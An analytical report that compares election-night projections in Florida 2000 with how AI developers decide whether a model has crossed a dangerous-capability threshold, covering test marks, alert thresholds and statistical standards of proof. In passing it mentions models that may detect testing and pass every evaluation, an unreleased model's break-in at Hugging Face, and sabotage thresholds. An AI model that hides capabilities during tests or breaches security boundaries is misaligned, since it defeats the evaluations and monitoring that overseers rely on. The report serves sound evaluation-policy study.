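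Ellis had a real conflict of interest, and Fox, which cleared him, was his employer. But the miscall can be explained without him. The VNS screens pointed to a Bush win, three other desks reached the same conclusion within four minutes, and Ellis's team had called Florida for Gore earlier in the evening. The committee's chairman, a Republican who had accused the networks of bias against Bush, said its investigation found no intentional bias.

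### What the reviews changed

Three outside journalists hired by CNN, including Konner, accused the networks of "a collective drag race on the crowded highway of democracy" in a report summarized in PBS NewsHour's *Election Night Errors* (2001). They wanted the networks to stop using exit polls and sample precincts for projections and rely only on counted votes. RTI disagreed and found VNS's methods generally sound. Biemer thought exit polls could still support a call if the desks had accurate estimates of the uncertainty.

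The record of calling races from exit polls is mixed. CNN had called 26 states from exit polls as soon as voting ended that night, all correctly. But the 1996 exit poll in New Hampshire had shown a commanding lead for the candidate who lost. CNN compromised by limiting exit poll calls to races with a large margin.

CBS and NBC reached opposite conclusions about where to put their decision desks. CBS's review recommended moving its analysts into the studio so that they would hear news from the field, while NBC's recommended isolating them from the pace and competition on the set, according to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*. Both problems were real. The AP's experience suggests that a desk needs more evidence from the ground but does not need to know what its rivals have announced. ABC decided to keep television sets out of its decision room.

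At the hearing, all five networks and the AP promised not to call a state until every poll there had closed. That keeps voters from hearing a result before they vote, but it would have done little for accuracy in Florida, where the data still showed a solid lead for Gore at 8:40. CNN's new rule against projecting a winner when the margin is under 1 percent would have blocked the Bush call, but the lead on the screens was about 0.9 percent, and a slightly larger counting error would have pushed it above the limit. CBS planned to demand stronger evidence in the closest races and to add a "leaning" category for races where a candidate's lead was solid but not conclusive.

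CNN also promised to pay for a second source of data in close states. By 2004, however, the networks and the AP were again sharing one system, run by the firms of Lenski and Mitofsky, whose desk had made both wrong calls. The networks had become more careful with their data, and Smolkin reported that they kept misleading early exit polls off the air that year.

### What carries over to AI thresholds

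An AI developer can make the same mistake with a precise test score that the desks made with a ratio of 3.2. Evidence from an independent source might reveal the error, as the AP's count did, but AI evaluators who use the same tests can all miss the same problem.

The networks wanted to announce a winner, but AI companies are under pressure not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, so their closest equivalent to a rushed projection is ruling out a dangerous capability too soon. A manager repeats Gawiser's mistake by asking the testers for a reason not to release a model and going ahead when they have none ready.

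Election calls and threshold calls differ most in how anyone learns whether they were right. The vote count exposed each Florida miscall within two and a half hours. VNS could also calculate that it had been right in 99.8 percent of nearly 900 contests since 1990, because officials eventually published a result for every one. No equivalent result shows whether a model has crossed a threshold. An attack might reveal a crossing that the developer missed, but a year without one proves little, since the safeguards may have worked or nobody may have tried. A developer therefore cannot work out how often its threshold calls are right.

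Votes are also fixed once the polls close, so a decision desk that waits learns more about a result that can no longer change. But better prompts and tools can make a model more capable after its tests. A developer's conclusion that a capability is ruled out may be correct in March and wrong by June, and the developer learns nothing by waiting unless it keeps testing.

Even in Florida, the true result depended partly on whether people meant the votes that voters believed they had cast or the votes that counted. An exit poll records how people believe they voted, and some of their ballots never counted. A *Miami Herald* analysis that a congressman read to the committee found that nearly one ballot in ten went unrecorded in majority-black precincts, compared with fewer than one in 38 in majority-white ones. Edelman agreed that this might account for some of the exit poll's error, but would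 not offer it as the reason for the miscall. Florida at least had election officials, and finally a court, to decide which votes counted, whereas the company that writes a capability threshold also settles disagreements about what it means.

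## Writing down in advance what will count as a crossing

An election decision desk can set its rule for calling a race months in advance because it knows the evidence will consist of a lead, a standard error and a number of uncounted ballots. AI developers often write a capability threshold before suitable tests exist, so they describe the danger in words and work out later which results would show that a model poses it.

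Six large developers had nearly the same biology threshold in May 2025, according to the *Issue Brief* (2025), a comparison by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Roughly, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped people with little scientific training to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. Every version relied on a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that developers have to judge for themselves how much help that is.

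The companies also chose different baselines. OpenAI measured a model's help against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon against whatever else was publicly available. If the baseline is updated as new models come out, as Amazon's is, each model may add only a little to what last year's models offered, and these small increases can add up to a large danger without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed year prevents that, but the older the baseline gets, the less accurately it shows what a new release adds.

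The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compared companies' 2025 frameworks and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI clearly mapped its thresholds to specific tests.

### OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold, phrase by phrase

Under the first criterion in OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can develop, "without human intervention", working attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

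"Many" has no number attached. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by the company's own specialists on a browser and the core of an operating system. Two products are not many, but a flaw in either could expose a huge number of machines, so the answer depends on whether one counts products, kinds of product or computers at risk.

"All severity levels" could mean that the model finds flaws of every grade in each system, that it finds at least one flaw of each grade somewhere, or that it can exploit even the worst flaws. The last reading is the furthest from the literal wording, but it makes the most sense, because a model that can exploit the worst flaws is no safer if it misses trivial ones.

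The word "hardened" matters most for Astra because the evidence on it is mixed. OpenAI describes both of its targets as hardened, and Astra broke into both. But Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target. Whether Astra met the definition therefore depends partly on whether "hardened" includes an up-to-date product with its normal defenses, or only one that somebody has locked down further.

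The phrase "without human intervention" is less strict than it sounds. OpenAI's specialists could supervise Astra for safety and check its results, but could not give it ideas. Astra's first browser attack worked only on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, so the specialists asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, and it did. One reader might count that request as an intervention, since a person noticed the shortfall and set the next task. Another might not, since the specialists chose the goal but didn't help Astra reach it.

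The word "can" does not specify how often the model must succeed or at what cost. A government can afford an attack that works once in a hundred expensive attempts, but a criminal gang perhaps cannot.

The second way to reach Critical is to plan and carry out a "novel" kind of attack on "hardened" targets, given only a high-level goal. The word "hardened" raises the same problem here, and "novel" adds another because most attacks recombine known techniques.

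When OpenAI announced on September 1 that Astra had crossed the threshold, it restated the definition more loosely, saying the model could exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This wording left out the severity levels and the critical systems, and it allowed a person to guide some of the steps. The announcement was a summary for general readers, and OpenAI resolved the doubts cautiously. But a company eager to release the same model could have read each phrase of the definition strictly and announced, from the same tests, that the model had not crossed the threshold.

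### Marks taken from human experts

A developer can narrow this freedom by naming a score. xAI, which makes the Grok models, went furthest in its August 2025 framework. According to the Future of Life Institute, the framework required xAI's models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Anyone with the results can check such a rule. But the biology number measures refusals rather than capability, so a model that knows how to make a weapon but reliably declines to explain it would pass. The Institute also found that xAI had not tied either number to a particular threat or safeguard.

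OpenAI's indicative scores are less binding, because passing one is only a sign of danger. For the High biology threshold, which concerns help to novices, OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and bases the indicative scores on human experts. It published two scores for Astra on each test. The higher score counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives an upper bound on what the model knows.

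| Test | Experts compared | Mark | Astra | Astra, refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published procedures | 19 scientists with PhDs | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on know-how | expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished procedures | 12 scientists with PhDs | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

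On three of the tests, the mark is about the 80th percentile of the experts' scores, so roughly four in five experts score no higher. The test of hands-on know-how uses the most common expert answer to each question, and those answers together are usually harder to beat than a typical expert's.

OpenAI counted three results above their marks and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. Only two results are above their marks if the scores are left unadjusted. The adjusted scores are upper bounds, which are the right figures for a company trying to rule out a danger, and OpenAI says it used the same adjustment in earlier system cards. But a developer that had not said in advance which score counts could choose after seeing both.

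Comparing a model's score with experts' scores makes it easier to interpret. A virology score of 56 percent is high relative to the virologists' average of 22 percent. But the expert groups are small. In a group of 12, the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and replacing one person could change it. The comparison is also indirect, because the threshold concerns novices. A model that answers questions better than a virologist may be little use to a novice who does not know which questions to ask or cannot carry out the answers in a laboratory.

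### Marks taken from a survey

No such comparison was available for OpenAI's Critical biology threshold. A model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the whole process without human help. There is no group of people whose ordinary test scores mark that level. OpenAI introduced three new tests that require a model to predict unpublished results of laboratory experiments, so the model could not have memorized the answers. OpenAI set the marks after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

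| What the model predicts | Mark | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How small changes affect a protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| How well certain viruses enter cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The protein score is the share of the variation in the measurements that the model's predictions account for, which was about 40 percent for Astra. The cell-entry score combines several measures. The evolution score is a negative log-likelihood, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the mutations that actually appeared. If it is an average per mutation in natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of *x* corresponds to a typical probability of *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>. The best result, 12.58, is then about 1 in 290,000, and the mark of 9.40 is about 1 in 12,000. To reach that mark,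 the model would have to give the right mutations about 24 times as much probability.

Astra also stayed below the mark on an older test about a virus used in gene therapy. Its score of 0.528, against a mark of 0.600, was the closest it came. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology.

OpenAI calls its approach preliminary and writes of each of the three new tests that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". The threshold for the evolution test has the firmest basis, because OpenAI also calculated how well one can predict mutations simply from where they usually occur. But that calculation shows what a simple method can achieve, not what would be dangerous. Nobody knows whether an expert using a model that scores 0.60 on proteins could design a new threat, or whether a score of 0.45 would be enough.

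Surveying experts is a reasonable way to set a mark when nobody knows where it should be, provided that readers can see how much the experts disagreed. OpenAI gives only the resulting marks. If the answers on proteins ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, some of the 14 experts would have considered Astra already close to the line. OpenAI also says that it was working on replacements for its older tests before it began testing Astra. It doesn't say when it settled the new marks, which matters because a mark chosen after the scores are in can't constrain the decision.

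OpenAI argues that the protein task is more constrained than open-ended design, so a model that does badly at it probably lacks the dangerous ability too. A high score would not prove that the model has that ability, because the protein task is easier. Low scores could also mislead, because the tests measure the model working without an expert, while the threshold covers what an expert could do with the model's help, and the expert might supply what the model lacks. The tests cover biological design but not creative ideation, which OpenAI names as another important bottleneck. This omission does no harm if design is an indispensable step and the model cannot help with it.

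### Trials with novices and the judgment of specialists

Studies of uplift, which measure how much more people succeed with a model's help, most closely match the wording of the biology thresholds. Researchers give some novices access to a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do in a laboratory. Panoplia Laboratories ran a randomized trial of this kind, partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on the trial's preliminary results.

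The participants had used several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the newer Gemini 3 Pro that Google DeepMind was assessing. The main weakness of such trials is that recruiting people and waiting for their experiments takes so long that the results tend to describe an earlier model. Volunteers also cannot build real weapons, so researchers have to choose a harmless task and argue that it resembles the dangerous one. OpenAI sensibly lets such studies overturn its High rating of Astra later, since they provide good evidence but take a long time.

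Specialists can also judge the evidence as a whole. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, although it admits that the right combination of evidence remains unclear. Specialists can consider behavior that no test designer expected, such as a model inventing an unusual way around an obstacle. But outsiders can't easily check the specialists' conclusion, and a company can choose which specialists to ask.

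Breaking the question into parts lets a critic dispute one estimate without rejecting the whole assessment. Google DeepMind did this for cyberattacks. It studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the previous 15 years and divided each into stages, from scouting the target to doing the damage. It asked specialists what each stage had cost and estimated how much of the work AI could take over. But with only one or two specialists for each attack, one person's mistake could change the result a lot. Asking several people separately and publishing the range of their answers would show how uncertain the estimates are.

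### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

All these methods try to establish where the capability threshold lies. An alert threshold is a lower one that gives a developer time to prepare. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels so that a model will not reach one of those levels unnoticed between assessments.

The right distance between the alert and the dangerous level depends on how fast models improve. Suppose a model at the dangerous level would score about 60 on some test, and scores can rise by 15 points between assessments. The alert then has to be at 45 or lower. If scores start rising twice as fast, it has to come down to 30. Google DeepMind's framework allows for such adjustments.

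When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company estimates how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. At least four Gemini models have reached one:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the cyber alert. Google DeepMind investigated and concluded that the model was below the critical level.
- Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the cyber alert as well as the one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that it had reached the critical level for weapons and took precautions, as The Decoder reported, but later analysis put it below.
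- Gemini 3 Pro reached the cyber alert in November 2025. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of the company's test and none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. The company kept its safeguards in place and judged that the model had not reached the critical level.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert but not the critical level, and the safeguards stayed active, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

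Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the weapons alert that Deep Think had reached, even though it did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on a virology test. Google DeepMind had rewritten its framework in between. A model met the old threshold if it could significantly assist a poorly resourced actor with scientific procedures and so substantially increase the ability to cause mass casualties. It meets the new one if its help in specified scenarios would lead to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

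Google DeepMind argues that the new version reflects real-world harm better, and it may be right, since a model can contain a lot of biological knowledge without making an attack more likely. The company also kept its weapons safeguards in place. But Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger an alert that an earlier model had triggered, even though it was at least as capable by some measures. Outsiders cannot tell how much of that change came from better analysis and how much from a more lenient rule. Google DeepMind could have shown this by assessing Gemini 3 Pro under both versions and publishing both results.

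Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, from April 2026, lets the company change an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if the company considers the risks acceptable and the model far from the critical level. Under the previous version, the response to a model still far from the critical level might be extra testing, which also remains an option. Some flexibility is necessary, because people soon ignore alerts that every model triggers. But the company can now change a threshold when it has the most to gain from doing so.

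Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause significant but less than severe harm. A model that reaches one needs an assessment even if it is far from the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains separate weapons assessments for tracked and critical levels.

### How rules go out of date

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. Because of saturation, OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used to judge whether a model was High in cybersecurity. Google DeepMind dropped several cyber tests because they added little to its main one. Companies also retire tests for other reasons. OpenAI is discarding two older tests for the Critical biology threshold. One of them scored DNA designs against another model's predictions, so a high score might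 only show skill at copying that model's mistakes.

Retiring a saturated test makes scientific sense, but it can change the conclusion about a model that has not itself changed. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests for the High biology threshold, the ones on hands-on know-how and unpublished procedures. Astra exceeded the mark on three of the four tests, including both of these. Without them, it would be above the mark on one test and below it on the other. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the status of a model and its successors until a replacement test gives a reason to change it.

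Frameworks also change. OpenAI called its own "a living document" in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, and Constantin says most of the text dates from December 2023. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Eleven days later, with that question still open, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to revise the framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the revision also followed a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by another unreleased OpenAI model.

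OpenAI had good reasons for the revision. It wanted a framework that dealt more fully with dangers during training, before any release, and it planned to involve outside organizations. But a company that rewrites its definitions while judging whether a model has crossed a threshold can avoid having to decide. OpenAI prevented this with Astra by deciding in September under the existing threshold. It would be safer to require that a model already in testing stay under the old version until the company has decided. The company could still add stricter requirements at once.

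### Fixed rules and discretion

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) argues that safety decisions are likely to become more ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. Early rules also give developers time to build safeguards that may take many months. These rules are harder to bend because the people who write them do not yet know whose release they will delay. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also asks signatories for "clear and measurable thresholds", with safety margins for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

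The argument for discretion is that a number fixed in advance may be badly chosen, and a model may be dangerous in a way that no test covers. CNN's 1 percent limit, for instance, would have stopped its Florida call for Bush, but only by luck.

Both sides have a point, but they are worried about different mistakes. A developer can keep most of the benefit of each approach by allowing discretion mainly in the cautious direction. It could declare a crossing even when every score was below its mark. To rule one out when scores were above their marks, it would need new evidence and a written explanation of why that evidence outweighed the scores. This would lead to more false alarms, which would strengthen the temptation to retire the tests that cause them.

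A more practical objection is that an exact list of worrying biological abilities could guide an attacker, so it needs to be kept secret. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic partly addressed this by sharing its list only with selected organizations, including the AI Safety Institute. An outside body that holds a dated copy can confirm that the company has not changed the rule, without making the details public.

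A usable advance rule would need to state:

- which tests count, or who will choose them and by what date if they do not exist yet
- the mark for each test, where it came from and how far the experts disagreed
- the version of the model, its tools, its budget, the number of attempts and the treatment of refusals
- how to combine the results, especially when they conflict
- the alert threshold and the longest permitted gap between assessments
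- the model's status if a test is saturated, flawed or unfinished, which should normally be "cannot rule out"
- who may depart from the rule, in which direction and with what explanation
- which version of the rule applies to a model already in testing.

For the Critical cyber threshold, such a rule might list ten widely used products and count a crossing if the model breaks into at least four of them. It could specify that each product is the current release with its normal protections on, and that the model gets one opening instruction, up to 72 hours and five attempts, at least one of which must succeed. Specialists would probably dispute all of these numbers, but they could do so before a release date depended on the result.

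## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Tests will leave some doubt about whether a model has crossed the threshold, however carefully the developer writes its rule. The developer therefore needs a standard of proof that sets how probable a crossing must be before it applies safeguards, or how improbable before it leaves them off. The right standard depends on the consequences of applying safeguards unnecessarily and of leaving them off when they are needed.

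### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of a missed crossing and *F* the cost of a false alarm. A developer that applies the safeguards wastes *F* if the model has not crossed, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. If it leaves them off, the loss is *M* when the model has crossed, so the expected loss is *pM*. Applying them is the better choice when

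*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, so *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a missed crossing does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should declare a crossing when its probability exceeds 1/51, or about 2 percent. A developer that follows this rule will apply safeguards even to a model that is 97 percent likely not to need them.

*M* is the average harm that the safeguards would prevent, which is much less than the cost of a full catastrophe. Suppose an attack would do $200 billion of damage, and leaving the safeguards off a model that has crossed the threshold makes the attack 5 percentage points more likely. *M* is then 5% of $200 billion, or $10 billion. If unnecessary safeguards cost $200 million, the ratio of *M* to that cost is 50. These figures are invented, but a developer would have to estimate the same quantities.

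A decision desk's standard follows from the same reasoning. Let *q* be the probability that the leading candidate has won, *W* the harm from a wrong call and *D* the harm from waiting when the leader has in fact won. Calling the race is better when (1 − *q*)*W* is less than *qD*, so *q* has to exceed *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a wrong call is 199 times as harmful as waiting, the required probability is 199/200, or 99.5 percent, the figure NBC uses.

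The two bars lie at opposite ends of the scale because the more serious mistake for a desk is to act when it shouldn't, while for a developer it is to fail to act when it should. The desk therefore has to be 99.5 percent sure before it names a winner, and the developer has to be about 98 percent sure that a model has not crossed the threshold before it leaves the safeguards off.

The formula also shows how much weight a company gives each error, based on how sure it must be before declaring a crossing. A company that waits until a crossing is more likely than not is treating the two errors as equally bad. One that waits until it is 95 percent sure is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed crossing. Few people would defend that ratio for biological weapons, but a company can adopt it without noticing by asking its testers for proof of danger.

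### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks, from earlier models and forecasts, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of having crossed a threshold. The developer's test flags 90 percent of models that have crossed and 15 percent of those that have not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to follow with a thousand imaginary models, of which 200 have crossed.

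The test flags 180 of those 200 and misses 20. It also flags 120 of the 800 harmless models and passes 680. Of the 700 models with a clean result, 20 have crossed, or 2.9 percent. That is a large drop from 20 percent, but it is still above the 2 percent bar, so the developer should apply the safeguards. (If the test had flagged the model, the probability would be 180 out of 300, or 60 percent.)

The developer then runs a second, independent test with the same error rates. Of the remaining models, 2 of the 20 that have crossed the threshold pass, as do 578 of the 680 harmless ones. The probability that a model passing both tests has crossed the threshold is 2 in 580, or 0.3 percent, so the developer can leave the safeguards off.

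This conclusion depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose instead that 5 percent of crossed models, or 10 of the 200, would pass every test, perhaps because they can tell when someone is testing them. The first test still misses 20 crossed models, including these 10. The second test catches nearly all of the other 10, but none of the 10 that pass every test. About 10.5 of the 588.5 remaining models have then crossed the threshold, or 1.8 percent, which is barely below the bar.

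A third clean result raises the figure slightly, to 2.0 percent, just above the bar. The third test wrongly flags about 87 more harmless models and catches almost no models that have crossed the threshold, so the invisible models make up a larger share of those left. If false flags tended to fall on the same harmless models each time, the figure would rise less or stay where it was, so more of the same testing would not help in either case.

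The table gives the number of clean results the developer would need for different cost ratios, starting from 20 percent.

| Cost of a missed crossing | Bar | If the tests are independent | If 5% of crossed models always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times a false alarm | 9.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 50 times | 2.0% | 2 | 2 |
| 100 times | 1.0% | 2 | no number is enough |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 3 | no number is enough |

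If the tests are independent, a developer that assigns a hundred times as much harm to a missed crossing needs only two more tests to rule one out. If the tests can't detect some of the models that have crossed, a developer that considers a missed crossing more than about 55 times as bad as a false alarm can never rule one out with these tests.

The example also assumes that the developer knows the test's error rates, that those rates apply to this model, and that the starting estimate of 20 percent is reasonable. It further assumes that the threshold is sharp enough for every model to be on one side or the other, and that the developer counts every result, including the inconvenient ones.

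*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives the same cost rule in a form that shows how strong the evidence must be. The strength of a clean result is the probability that a crossed model would produce it divided by the probability that a harmless model would, here 10/85, or 0.12. A smaller ratio is stronger evidence of safety. This ratio must be at or below 1/(*L* × *O*), where *L* is the cost ratio and *O* is the starting odds. With a cost ratio of 50 and starting odds of 20 to 80, the limit is 0.08, so one clean result is not enough, but two have a combined strength of 0.014 and meet it.

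How much evidence a clean result provides depends on how often the testing campaign succeeds against safe models as well as unsafe ones. In Kaur's illustration, one clean result from a campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones is stronger evidence than five clean results from a campaign that succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of safe ones. If a developer reports only how often its testers break unsafe models, readers can't judge how much a clean result should reassure them.

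Kaur also applies the rule to tests that measure how often a model produces something harmful. Suppose a regulator thinks an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay, starts from even odds, and wants to distinguish a harm rate of 1 percent from half that rate. The regulator would need to see no harmful answers to 915 independent prompts. For a rate of one in 10,000, it would need about 92,000 prompts. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100. If a model gives no harmful answers on a suite of that size, the result can therefore be good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones.

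### Testing more than once

Developers test each model many times, so they face the same problem of repeated looks as the Florida desks. If each test gives a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless models, ten independent tests of a harmless model have a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) of giving at least one false alarm. A developer that treats any single flag as a crossing will therefore raise many false alarms, and its staff will soon find reasons to dismiss flags.

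The opposite habit, testing until a model gets a clean result and then stopping, is more dangerous. If a model that has crossed the threshold has a 10 percent chance of passing each test, it has about a 65 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests. The developer may have a good reason for each repeat, such as a bug in the test or a new version of the model, and still clear most of the dangerous models it tests.

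Sequential testing, the remedy VNS's reviewers recommended after Florida, limits the total risk of error across all the looks. The simplest version splits that risk equally among them. If a developer will look ten times and accepts a 5 percent overall risk of a false alarm, it allows a 0.5 percent risk each time. Group sequential methods, which medical researchers use in clinical trials, divide the risk more efficiently among planned looks.

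A newer approach does not need a planned schedule. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes it as a bet against a hypothesis, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In the example test, a skeptic starts with $1 and bets that the model has not crossed the threshold. Each clean result multiplies the skeptic's money by 85/10, or 8.5, and each flag divides it by 6. If the model has crossed, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 8.5 + 0.9 × 1/6 = 1, so the skeptic breaks even on average.

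A player in a fair game has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The developer can therefore check the total after every test, stop as soon as it reaches $20, and wrongly clear no more than 5 percent of models that have crossed the threshold. Two clean results bring the total to about $72. If the first result is a flag, the developer then needs three clean results to reach $20. The 5 percent limit no longer holds if some models that have crossed the threshold always pass, because the bet is not fair against them.

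*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) compared several methods and found that a properly calibrated group sequential rule was the best at detecting real effects, while the betting method had moderate power but remained valid under any testing schedule. A developer that can fix its testing dates in advance should probably use the group sequential method. Most developers can't do this, because testers follow up whatever looks suspicious. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the betting method to audits of this kind, in which nobody chooses the cases or the stopping point beforehand.

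Bayes' rule does not automatically solve the problem either. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayesian evidence is unaffected by the choice of when to stop collecting data only under specific conditions, though many researchers believe it is always unaffected.

More testing is worth the delay only if the result could change the decision. In the example with independent tests and a cost ratio of 50, the developer would apply the safeguards after either result of the first test, so that test is useful only because it makes a second one useful. After one clean result, the lowest expected loss available without more testing is 0.97*F*. A second test reduces that to 0.29*F*, so it is worth running if the expense and delay total less than about 0.68*F*. After two clean results, a third test would reduce the expected loss by less than 0.01*F*, so the developer should normally stop.

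Waiting for more evidence is riskier if people are already using the model, because they may be exposed to a dangerous model in the meantime. A developer can avoid most of that risk by applying the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with Astra, although the delay still costs money.

### Showing danger or showing safety

Before any testing, the model in the example has a 20 percent chance of having crossed the threshold, which is ten times the bar, so the developer should apply safeguards unless it finds evidence of safety. A much smaller model might start at 0.1 percent, and the developer can reasonably leave safeguards off unless it finds evidence of danger. The burden of proof depends on whether the starting probability is above or below the bar.

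In rough outline, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a full assessment only if a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. "Notably more capable" meant a fourfold increase in a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, or six months of accumulated improvements in getting results out of a model. Because Anthropic always compared the new model with the last one fully assessed, a series of small improvements would eventually trigger an assessment.

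For a model that needed the assessment, Anthropic had to make a positive case for safety. It had to:

- show that it had considered the most likely and serious ways someone could misuse the model
- produce strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources could not get useful enough results from a version without safety training
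- forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of testing.

If the case failed, Anthropic promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." It would then apply the stronger safeguards and check that the model did not need the next level. An inconclusive test therefore had the same practical effect as a positive one, which removed much of the incentive to test badly.

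The weak point was the word "unlikely" in Anthropic's standard, which required the company to find that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible techniques. Some people would call a 20 percent chance unlikely, but if missing a threshold is 50 times as bad as declaring one wrongly, the developer needs the chance to be below 2 percent. Two executives could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether Anthropic had met its standard.

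Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also doesn't state the probability required, and the standard varies between thresholds. The sabotage threshold covers AI systems if it is "plausible" that they could carry out serious sabotage, so a fairly small probability is enough. The research-automation threshold applies if Anthropic determines that its models could replace its researchers, or that progress has accelerated dramatically, which seems to require a much higher probability. Anthropic must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. This makes the downsides of caution explicit, but nobody can check its judgment without knowing how much weight it gives to the benefits and the risks.

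### What a false alarm costs

The burden of the Astra call gives a rough idea of *F*. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, though this varied widely between tasks. If a monitor flagged that a model might have broken a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI later extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra that involved tools, "with significant compute cost".

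OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI says that run restarted on August 28.

Only some of these expenses belong in *F*. The two-week pause followed the break-in at Hugging Face, which involved a different model. OpenAI also required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier release, used tools in training or tests, so it would have paid for much of the monitoring whatever it decided about Astra. The threshold decision itself added monitoring for all of Astra's other tool use and triggered the security rules that kept many of its workloads paused. Counting every expense from that summer would overstate the cost of the decision and make the bar look higher than it should be.

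OpenAI's checks might delay or stop defensive cybersecurity work, among other tasks. If that leaves flaws unrepaired for longer, unnecessary safeguards do some harm of their own, and the developer should take that harm into account.

A false alarm can also bring benefits. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them, and said that doing so let it develop and refine the protections in advance. It also expected the system that screened conversations to add only moderate computing costs, and it kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed they were unnecessary. Once a company has built such a system, protecting the next model costs less. If *F* falls by half and *M* stays the same, a 2 percent bar drops to 1 percent, so developers should become more willing to apply safeguards as they get better at providing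 them.

### Can anyone measure these probabilities?

One objection to the cost rule is that nobody knows the probability that a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that estimates of AI risk are mostly qualitative, and that the numbers often come from experts rather than historical data. Companies mostly avoid giving numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 0 percent on stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers.

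Other industries set numerical limits, called risk thresholds, on the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives two examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, the annual risk of death that each plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

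*Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed something similar for AI. If a company set the start of Anthropic's fourth safety level at a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 before safeguards, the third level would start at a hundredth of that, or 1 in a million.

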